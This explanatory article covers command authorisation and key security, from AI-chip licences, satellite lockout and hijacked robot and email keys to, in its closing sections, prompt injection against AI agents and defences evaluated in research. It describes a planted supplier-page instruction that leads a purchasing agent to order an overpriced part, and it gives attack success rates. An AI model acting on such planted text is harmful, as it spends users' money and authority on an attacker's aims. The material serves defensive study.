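Some researchers want to apply leases to the specialised chips that train and run AI models in data centres. A chip would work only while it had a current licence, signed by a regulator or another authoriser. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware:

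1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that carries its own device number and the regulator's signature. The licence's number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
2. The chip permanently records the licence number, so the same licence can't work twice, and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
4. When it reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it receives another licence.

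The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which is just under a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that someone can deliver the licence on a physical drive, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

The main argument for licences is that they work on chips nobody can find. A regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection, but it can refuse to issue the next licence. A stolen chip would then soon lose most of its value. In the version outlined in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity when its licence expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licences as a "pause button"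 that governments or international bodies could use to halt large AI projects on hardware already in use.

A chip's owner has strong reasons to attack the mechanism and unlimited physical access to it. Owners could save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, the regulator could demand signed evidence from each chip that it had used its old licences. Physical tampering is harder to prevent, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers firmware licences very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, although security cameras and similar measures might help.

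A later hardware design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and needs its own licence. A challenge-response check prevents licences from being reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. The design has not been built, so these figures are estimates.

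The allowance in this design returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a power cut every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before it could work again.

### Objections to chip licences and their status in 2026

The most serious objection is that a mechanism for disabling chips gives attackers a new target. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's processors are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, raises a similar concern. Requiring licences only for data-centre chips would reduce this risk, but hospitals and other essential services may depend on data centres too.

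An attacker who stole the authoriser's private key could license any chip, and one who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable every chip. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If the network fails, licences that last for days would allow time to deliver new ones by another route. But they would also let a chip run for days after the regulator decided to stop it, so they would work poorly in a fast-moving emergency.

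US lawmakers have so far focused on locating chips rather than licensing them. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use tracking or inventory checks to detect smuggling. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a version that expressly does not direct the government to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Run licences would probably count as a kill switch because they stop the chip from working.

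The bill's supporters and the industry disagreed about whether even tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and his account does not cover licences.

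*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirmed on 9 December that the defence bill included language from it. NVIDIA announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that the company described such software as strictly observational when introducing it as an option. NVIDIA could learn that a chip had been smuggled but could not switch it off, so chip licences remain a proposal.

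### When the owner is locked out

A verifier that rejects every invalid command will also reject its owner's commands if the keys, counters or clocks no longer match. This is called lockout. A drone's owner can usually recover by plugging in a cable or removing a memory card, but a satellite's owner can't physically reach it.

The Sentinels, which observe the Earth for the European Union's Copernicus programme, were the first European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft to authenticate commands. Koller and Fischer described the design in *Spacecraft operations with a security aspect*, shortly before the first launch. Each command carries a 128-bit MAC and a counter, and the spacecraft checks the counter against a window, as in SDLS.

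Cosmic radiation can flip a bit in the spacecraft's memory. If the bit is part of the key, the spacecraft computes a different MAC for every genuine command and rejects them all. The operators have done nothing wrong, and no attacker is involved. ESA took several precautions:

- Each spacecraft has two security units with separate keys. If one fails, operators can send commands through the other.
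- Session keys, which authenticate ordinary commands, are in rewritable memory, and operators replace them regularly. Master keys are in permanent memory that nobody can change after launch.
- Commands to the security unit have a session key of their own, so damage to the ordinary command key does not prevent operators from replacing it.
- If a session key is damaged, operators can use a special recovery master key to regain control.

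Operators encrypt new session keys with a master key and send them over the ordinary radio link. This lets them change session keys throughout a mission of seven years or more without revealing the keys to eavesdroppers.

Counters and clocks can cause lockout too. Savchenko considers a receiver that rejects a spacecraft's emergency messages if they are more than two seconds old. If the spacecraft's clock is wrong, perhaps because of false GPS signals, the receiver may reject a genuine distress message. A power failure while the spacecraft is saving its counter can also corrupt the stored value. Savchenko recommends keeping several versions of the counter, each with a checksum. After a restart, the spacecraft takes the highest valid value and adds 1 before transmitting.

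### What a recovery route gives up

An attacker who obtains the owner's key can use any route that lets the owner back in. Adding a second security unit makes lockout much less likely, because both units would have to fail, but it also makes a break-in more likely, because the keys to either unit are enough. Suppose each unit has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and a 0.1% chance of having its keys stolen. If all these events are independent, a second unit cuts the chance of lockout from 1% to 0.01% but raises the chance of a break-in from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

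That tradeoff is worthwhile for a satellite. The increase in risk may also be smaller than it appears, because ESA generates and stores all the Sentinel keys in one isolated unit on the ground, so a thief who reached one set could probably take both.

Radiation is less likely to damage the permanent master keys, but operators can't replace a stolen one. They can apparently switch to another master key already on board, so the number loaded before launch limits how many thefts the mission can survive.

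A receiver can also recover by temporarily relaxing a check. Savchenko suggests that ground control could ignore the timestamps and rely on the counter until the clocks agree again. This restores contact, but a counter alone can't detect delayed messages. An attacker might disturb the clock to make operators drop the time check. The relaxed rule should therefore cover as few messages as possible and end automatically.

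### Should a stop command need a signature?

Polish trains have a "radio-stop" function that lets someone halt them by radio in an emergency. It has no encryption or authentication, according to Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*, and in August 2023 people used it repeatedly without permission.

More than 20 trains stopped near Szczecin at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. After some of the stops, the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin played over the radio. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal* (2023) reports that passengers near Szczecin were not in danger.

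More incidents followed elsewhere. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. Investigators accused them of sending the signal three times on a Sunday morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains had been stopped or delayed by 28 August. The next day, unauthorised signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

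*Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said anyone could have sent the stop signal, including "teenagers trolling", because railway enthusiasts had discussed it online for years. A reader's comment under the post makes the case for leaving such a signal open to anyone, using the example of *The Railway Children*, a novel and film in which children wave a red flag to stop a train before it crashes. The driver doesn't know who they are, and the train would have crashed if a rule had required them to prove their identity first.

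Whether to accept unsigned stops depends on which mistake costs more. It makes sense to accept them when

F × C < R × H

where F is the number of forged stops a year that a signature would prevent, C is the average cost of each, R is the number of genuine stops a signature check would wrongly refuse, and H is the average harm from each refusal.

Suppose a railway expects 50 forged stop commands a year, each costing €20,000, mostly in delays, for a total of €1 million. It also expects 1,000 genuine emergency stop commands a year, and a signature check would refuse one in 500 of them because of an expired certificate, a damaged key or a wrong clock. If one in ten of those refusals leads to an accident costing €50 million, each refusal costs €5 million on average. The two refusals expected each year would then cost €10 million, so the railway should accept unsigned stop commands.

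Better equipment could change the answer. Requiring signatures costs the same as not requiring them when the check refuses one genuine stop in 5,000. If the railway reduced errors to one in 10,000, refusals would cost €500,000 a year, and requiring signatures would be cheaper, not counting the equipment.

These numbers are invented, and the number of forged stops is the hardest to estimate. It can rise suddenly once people learn how easy the attack is, and a hostile state could stop many trains when delays would do the most damage. A sudden stop can also be dangerous, which is one of the risks of CVE-2025-1727, the American rail flaw.

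A drone fleet whose stop command cuts the motors should instead require a signature on that command. Suppose the fleet would face five forged stops a year, each dropping a drone onto a busy street at an average cost of €400,000. Accepting unsigned stops would cost €2 million a year. If a signature check wrongly refused one genuine stop a year, the operator could often resend it or order a landing, so the average harm might be €100,000.

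The same fleet might still accept an unsigned order to hover for thirty seconds, since a forged one would usually waste only a little time and battery charge. The drone would need a limit on how often it obeyed, or an attacker could repeat the order until the battery ran low. A railway could accept an unsigned stop but let a dispatcher end it with a signed message, after checking that the line was clear. If a forged stop then caused a delay of ten minutes instead of two and a half hours, C would fall sharply without the railway refusing any genuine stop.

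Signatures also give less protection to a machine that runs on a lease, because an attacker can stop it by jamming, without forging anything. Jamming is still harder than sending one false message, since the attacker has to stay within range and keep transmitting until the lease runs out.

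## How keys are stored, replaced and stolen

Requiring a signature on a stop command keeps out people without the key, but not someone who has copied it. A thief may be able to steal the key at any time from its creation until no copies remain.

| Stage | Usual weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A guessable passphrase, or one key for every machine the factory makes | A random key for each machine |
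| Installation | The key crosses a link that others can read, or a stranger installs one first | A cable, before the machine leaves the workshop |
| Storage | Copies in ordinary files, logs and backups | A chip that never releases the key, and fewer copies |
| Use | An intruder on the computer can have anything signed | Narrow authority for each key, and a record of every signature |
| Rotation | Staff postpone it because it is manual and risky | Automatic replacement, and alerts for old keys |
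| Destruction | Copies survive on discarded equipment, and verifiers still accept the key | Erase the copies and remove the key from every verifier |

### From the cable to the memory card

MAVLink recommends that the ground station generate the drone's key and send it to each device separately over a secure link, such as a USB cable. A device must never automatically forward the message containing the key, because a drone that received it by cable could repeat it over Wi-Fi. Under PX4's signing instructions, the drone accepts a new key only over USB, so nobody can replace the key by radio.

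PX4 stores the key in a 40-byte file on the memory card, with 32 bytes for the key and eight for the saved time. It keeps the key out of the drone's settings, which a ground station can read by radio. The file's permissions allow only its owner's account to open it, but someone who puts the card in a laptop can bypass them.

According to PX4's documentation, the card is no less secure than the USB port, because removing the card and changing the key over USB both require physical access. This argument is reasonable when someone wants to switch signing off, but less convincing when they want to copy the key, because the owner will soon notice a changed key but may never notice a copied one.

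Keys can also leak through flight logs, which drone owners often post online to get help with a fault. MAVLink's guide says devices should leave the key-setting message out of their logs or overwrite the key in it. They should also strip the tags from recorded packets, which makes it harder for an attacker to collect material for guessing the key.

Deleting the key file before selling a drone may not erase the key, since a memory card can keep deleted data until something overwrites it. The seller can destroy the card. If other drones use the same key, also changing the key on them is safer, because any forgotten copies of the old key become useless.

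### Removing one ground station

Suppose an operator has 40 drones and five ground stations, and someone steals one station's laptop. If all the devices share a key, technicians have to load a new one on the 40 drones and the other four stations. They can't safely send it over an unencrypted radio link, because the thief could read it. During the changeover, each station needs the old key for some drones and the new key for others.

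| Arrangement | Work needed to exclude the stolen station | What a captured drone gives away |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Load a new key on 44 devices | The key to the whole fleet |
| A separate key for each pair of drone and station | Delete one key on each of 40 drones | Five keys, all for that drone alone |
| A certificate for each station | Stop renewing one certificate, or revoke it | No key that can command another drone |

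If each station had its own key, the operator could tell each drone by radio to delete the stolen station's key, because that order contains no secret. The other four stations would keep working. MAVLink's libraries allow only one key per link, so this approach needs other software.

With certificates, each drone stores the public key of the operator's certification authority and accepts any station with a current certificate. If a station is stolen, the authority can stop renewing its certificate, and nobody has to change anything on the drones. But each drone then needs a reliable clock, and digital signatures take up more space than MACs.

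Separate credentials are of little use if each one has too much authority. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes Shark robot vacuums that each had a certificate for connecting to the cloud service of their manufacturer, SharkNinja. Someone who took the certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found this tested it on two vacuums he had bought. SharkNinja had corrected the permissions in the cloud by 20 July 2026, so owners did not need to install anything.

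### The same key in every robot

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes some of the most affordable walking robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that its four-legged Go2 and B2 and its humanoid G1 and H1 all used the same hard-coded keys. A hard-coded key is part of the software, so owners can't change it, and anyone who extracts it from one of these robots has it for all of them.

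The keys protected the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker with the keys could combine them with a second flaw to take full control of a robot within Bluetooth range, then copy its data or block later updates. The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby.

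Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) also found static keys in the proprietary encryption of a humanoid robot already on sale.

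Unitree's software updates had a similar weakness, listed as CVE-2026-1442. The company encrypted its update files with a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the robots' own software contained the information needed to work out that key. An attacker could therefore alter an update and re-encrypt it, and a robot could not distinguish it from a genuine one. A field described as a signature contained only an ordinary hash, which anyone can compute.

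*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a disclosure by the security research group AHA!, suggests that Unitree sign its robots' updates with a private key that only the company holds. The robots would need only the public key to verify them. An altered update could replace a robot's whole operating system, but AHA! knew of no public method for installing one without the owner's knowledge. The group did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing past hostility to such reports.

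In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, disclosed two ways to take full control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One involved a key specific to the individual robot, which should have been safer than a key shared by every model. But Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The other involved a fixed key in a file that any user account on the robot could read, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

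Unitree responded better this time. It added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him $6,700 in rewards. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that firmware released on 1 September is supposed to block the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it. He tested the attack's spread on only two robots in one room, so it is uncertain how well it would work across a larger group.

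### What a thief can do with a signing key

Someone who steals the purchasing agent's token gets only the agent's authority, which covers orders of up to €400 from two suppliers until 31 December. A thief with the workshop manager's private key can write new tokens, which could have a limit of €40,000, an expiry date in 2030 and the thief's own public key in the holder field.

Proof of possession would not stop the thief, who has the private key that matches the forged token. Revoking tokens one at a time or raising the epoch number would not help either, because the thief can sign another token with a new identifier and the current epoch number.

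If a supplier checks every token with the issuer, it may catch one forged with a stolen key, provided the issuer keeps a record of the tokens it has issued and compares each token with it. If the issuer checks only the signature and a list of revoked tokens, the forgery will pass. The reliable remedy is to replace the signing key and have every supplier reject the old one, which also cancels all the legitimate tokens signed with the old key.

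Planned rotation can avoid that interruption. The issuer first sends suppliers the new public key, then starts signing with the new private key. The suppliers drop the old public key once the last token signed with the old private key has expired. After a theft, the issuer can't allow this overlap, because the thief could keep signing valid tokens during it.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

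In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that investigators have linked to China, used forged tokens to read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 individual accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, found that the group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

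The key was authorised only for consumer accounts and should not have worked on those of organisations. But Microsoft had begun publishing the public keys for both systems in one place, without adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell the keys apart. Some applications, including email, therefore accepted a token with a valid signature from either kind of key.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert for old keys. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule and its services had stopped accepting it, the tokens would have failed in 2023, no matter how or when the group obtained the key.

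The State Department noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June 2023, and the next day a detection rule it had written raised several alerts. The rule used a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. The earliest known access was on 15 May and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, so the exposure lasted at least 40 days, including 31 before anyone noticed. The intrusion may have begun earlier, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

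Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft. In September 2023, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. It later told the board that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct its public account until March 2024. Microsoft also suspected that the theft was connected to the group's 2021 break-in to its corporate network, but had no specific evidence. Because it is unknown how the group obtained the key, the board could not rule out that it had taken others.

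The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Other large cloud companies already had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The board recommended that the industry strengthen its controls on credentials and provide basic security logs at no extra charge. In September 2024, Microsoft reported that its public and US government clouds kept the signing keys for both systems in hardware key stores and rotated them automatically.

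### Keys that never leave the hardware

A hardware key store generates a private key inside a protected device and signs data on request without releasing the key, so a copied memory card or crash dump would not contain it. Data centres use hardware security modules for this, and a drone can carry a small chip called a secure element.

An intruder who controls the computer can still use the device to sign tokens. Removing the intruder stops this, whereas a copied key could still be used to sign, but the intruder may already have collected signed tokens. A short maximum lifetime doesn't prevent their later use, because the intruder can prepare tokens dated next month or next year. The issuer should therefore replace the key after a break-in, even if nobody copied it.

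The signing device usually can't check the content of what it signs. It often receives only a hash, which doesn't show whether a token allows €400 or €40,000. A separate program has to check the token first, and the device must accept requests only from that program.

A secure element also gives little protection to a fleet that shares one MAC key. Someone who captures a drone may be unable to extract the key but might still get the chip to compute tags for commands to the other 39 drones. With digital signatures, the drone stores only a public key, but it must protect that key from replacement, because anyone who can replace it with their own can command the drone.

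The hardware itself may have flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models had found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips. The flaw has since been patched. Owners can also be locked out if a device holding the only copy of a key breaks, so operators usually keep a second device or an encrypted backup.

### Requiring several people to sign

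Petrie's proposal, described earlier, would require several independent parties to sign each chip licence. In the simplest version, each party has its own key, and the verifier requires, for example, valid signatures from two of three known parties. The signatures show who approved the licence, but they make the message longer, and the verifier has to support the rule.

Another method divides a key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 5x and gives three holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Together, the holders of 12 and 17 can see that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its height at x = 0 must be 7. The holder of 12 alone can't work out the key, because a line through one point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems do similar arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so a single share reveals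 nothing about the key.

Rebuilding a split key to sign a message would put the whole key on one computer, where an intruder could copy it. Threshold signing avoids this by having each holder use their share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into an ordinary signature that existing verifiers can check. The holders can also create the shares together, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

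The number of holders required affects both theft and availability. Suppose that each share has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, that each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, and that these events are independent:

| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign | Time when nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

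Requiring two of three key holders to sign protects against both theft and loss better than relying on a single holder. The advantage shrinks if all three use the same software, since one flaw could expose every holder's share of the key. Holders can also conspire or approve the same misleading request. Gathering signatures takes time, so this method suits software updates and new certificates better than an emergency stop.

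### Machines that outlast their algorithms

An attacker may be able to calculate a private key instead of stealing it. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Longer keys make this much harder, but a satellite or railway controller may stay in service for decades with the key length its designers chose.

PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September 2026, breaking the February 2020 public record for factoring an RSA challenge number.

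In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key, the size of the newly factored RSA-260, has a security level of 74 bits. This means that breaking it takes about as much work as trying every 74-bit key. Each additional bit of security doubles the work. A standard formula gives about 80 bits of security for a 1,024-bit RSA key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. A large organisation could probably break a 1,024-bit key, which would take roughly 64 times as much work as RSA-260. A 2,048-bit key would take about 69 billion times as much work as RSA-260, so the new record does not threaten it.

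Elliptic-curve signatures may face a more urgent problem. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name any algorithms, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These curves include P-256 and the one behind Ed25519 signatures. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Cryptographers sometimes call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than expected but still impractical, so these reports don't establish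 that anyone can forge a signature today.

*NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will reject P-256 keys belonging to certification authorities from 15 March 2027. This plan is consistent with the inference but doesn't confirm it, because Google gave no reason. NIST has said it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, after reviewing separate research by Anthropic on the mathematics behind them.

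A browser can drop an algorithm in a routine update. A drone or satellite can do the same only if its designers left room for the change, and the order of the steps is important:

1. While the old algorithm is still secure, the operator signs an update with the old key. The update contains the new algorithm and a new public key.
2. The machine checks the update and installs it.
3. The operator sends a test command signed with the new key.
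4. Once that works, the machine stops accepting the old key.

If the operator waits until someone can forge the old signatures, an attacker can install their own key by sending the same kind of update. The operator would then have to reach the machine by cable, which isn't possible if the machine is in orbit. Skipping the fourth step also leaves the machine exposed, because an attacker can keep using the old algorithm.

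An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later with a quantum computer, but a forged command works only while a machine still accepts the old key. An operator who switches to post-quantum signatures before quantum computers can forge the old ones therefore loses little, apart from the value of old signed logs as evidence. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to make this switch by 2031. They also report that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet switch.

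Some machines will never be able to switch to post-quantum signatures. If the old public key and the program that checks it are in permanent memory, no update can replace them. A small processor may also lack the memory for the new signatures. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The buyer of a machine that has to last twenty years should ask to see its signature algorithm changed before paying for it.

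## Properly authorised commands that are still wrong

If the algorithm is sound and the key is well kept, a drone can confirm that an order was signed with the depot's key. The mathematics does not prove that the right person sent the order, that the person meant it, or that the drone should carry it out. People are tempted to infer all three from a valid signature, but they can all be false even when the verifier works perfectly.

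| Tempting conclusion | Why it can be false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The right person sent it | Someone else has the key | Storm-0558 read email with tokens signed by Microsoft's own key |
| The sender meant it | Someone deceived the sender | A caller poses as a customer, and the depot signs an order to take the parcel to the caller's address |
| The sender meant it | The sender made a mistake | An operator picks drone 7 from a list instead of drone 9 and orders it to land |
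| The drone should do it | The sender has a harmful aim | An operator with authority over the area sends the drone to hover outside a former partner's window |

Mistakes by authorised people can do damage on a large scale. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. The employee said in a written statement that an unannounced drill had seemed like a real attack. A signature on the alert would have been valid because the employee was authorised to send alerts. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

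Checks on the content of an order can catch some of these cases. A drone could be programmed to land only at approved sites, whoever signs the order. That would block many mistyped coordinates and limit what a thief could do with the key, but it would not stop an order to land at the wrong approved site. A harmful order from an authorised operator is harder to catch, because it may look just like a legitimate one. Requiring a second person's signature helps only if that person knows enough to object.

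### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program can also be led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy described the standard example in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*.

A computer company let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging information, and when one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

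The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The operating system correctly identified the compiler and checked its permission. The check didn't detect that the compiler was using that permission for the customer's request instead of for its own statistics.

Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which combine the name of a file with the authority to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, which the compiler would use to write the debugging information. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so could not give the compiler one.

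### An agent that obeys a supplier's web page

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted content. Suppose the workshop manager asks the purchasing agent to replace a worn bearing. A €40 part would do, but a supplier's catalogue page contains planted text saying that safety rules require a €380 one. The agent therefore orders the expensive bearing and signs the request.

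The supplier's verifier accepts the request because the signature is valid, the request is new, and the agent's token allows it to buy bearings for up to €400. A longer key or a stricter identity check would not change this, because the agent did send the request.

Labelling a text's source as trusted doesn't solve the problem either. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies such attacks and notes that a trusted label neither guarantees harmless content nor authorises every instruction in it. For example, a colleague's signed email may include a paragraph they copied from an attacker's website.

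Training can make models much harder to fool. The method in *SecPO* (2026) cut the success rate of attacks on one model by about a factor of ten, and the average cost of a successful attack rose from about $6 to $35. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one set of test environments, the agent also finished its assigned task, so a user who checked only the result might have noticed nothing.

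Vague requests make these attacks easier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. When the user delegated the choice of action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", a standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of task in which the user specified more. The manager's request for a bearing named the action but let the agent choose the part, and the attacker exploited that choice.

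### What narrow authority does limit

If a model is fooled, the damage depends on what it is authorised to do. Muruaga (2026) measured this in *Bounded Agents* by assuming the attack on the model had already worked. The test let an agent make one legitimate tool call, then inserted the attacker's call, so the model's resistance to manipulation did not affect the result.

Muruaga's system runs outside the model. It narrows authority at each delegation, compares each action with a task declared at the start, and forbids dangerous combinations of actions. An agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, but not to do both in one session. A token that only lists the two permissions can't express that rule.

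The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks with simulated tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. Without the system, attempts to send private data out succeeded in 75–100% of cases, depending on the type of task. The system stopped all of them. Comparing actions with the declared task cut the success rate for destroying data from 38.6% to 4.0% and for manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. But task completion also fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings.

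Manipulation is probably harder to stop because it often uses the same kind of action as the real task. A system that doesn't examine every detail of a payment can't easily distinguish paying the wrong account from paying the right one. Muruaga expressly doesn't address whether an authorised action is the right one, so the €380 bearing would pass.

### Marking trusted instructions for the model

Some researchers have tried to give the model itself a way to recognise genuine instructions. An early attempt was the method that Suo (2024), in *Signed-Prompt*, tested on commands to delete files:

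1. The user types "delete this file".
2. A separate program, the encoder, replaces "delete" with a secret word, "toeowx".
3. The assistant's model has learned to turn "toeowx" into a real deletion command and the ordinary word "delete" into an error code.
4. Conventional software carries out only the real command.

An email containing the words "delete all emails" doesn't go through the encoder, so the model should produce only the error code.

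Suo built one version by prompting GPT-4 and another by training a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B. Neither carried out any of the attackers' unsigned commands, including indirect hints and commands in several languages. GPT-4 carried out all the users' signed commands, while ChatGLM-6B carried out 73% to 100% of them, depending on the type of wording.

Despite the name, the method uses no cryptographic signature. The secret word is a password that stays the same for every command, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it, as with the SatNOGS-COMMS radio. The word also covers only the verb, so if the user asks the assistant to delete the files listed in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses the files. The attackers in Suo's test only asked for deletions and didn't try to learn the secret word or persuade the model to ignore its rule.

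Similar methods did poorly in later tests against more determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. One was spotlighting, which marks text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted input. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a public contest also found 265 successful attacks on it. Signed-Prompt was not among the twelve, but it depends on the model following a similar rule, so its perfect score is weak evidence of security.

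Real signatures can at least prevent forged labels. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) describes a system that signs each section of a prompt along with a label such as "trusted" or "untrusted". In one test, an attacker's text contained fake markers that ended the untrusted section and started a trusted one. A gateway rejected the prompt before it reached the model because the new section's signature was invalid. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a related check that attaches a hash to each prompt.

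A model may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a section correctly labelled as untrusted, so the attacker doesn't need to forge the label. The signature protects the label from forgery but doesn't force the model to treat the text as untrusted.

### Letting the model propose and another program decide

The alternative is to enforce the rule outside the model. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a controller that separates signed instructions from all other text. The model can read both, but only a signed instruction can release a template of permitted actions, and a gate refuses any proposed action that doesn't fit a released template. The accompanying proof shows that an attacker who can't forge signatures can't get an action that doesn't fit a released template through the gate. A harmful action that does fit would still pass.

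CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also controls where the details of an action come from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) outlines how it works. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data and applies a policy before every tool call.

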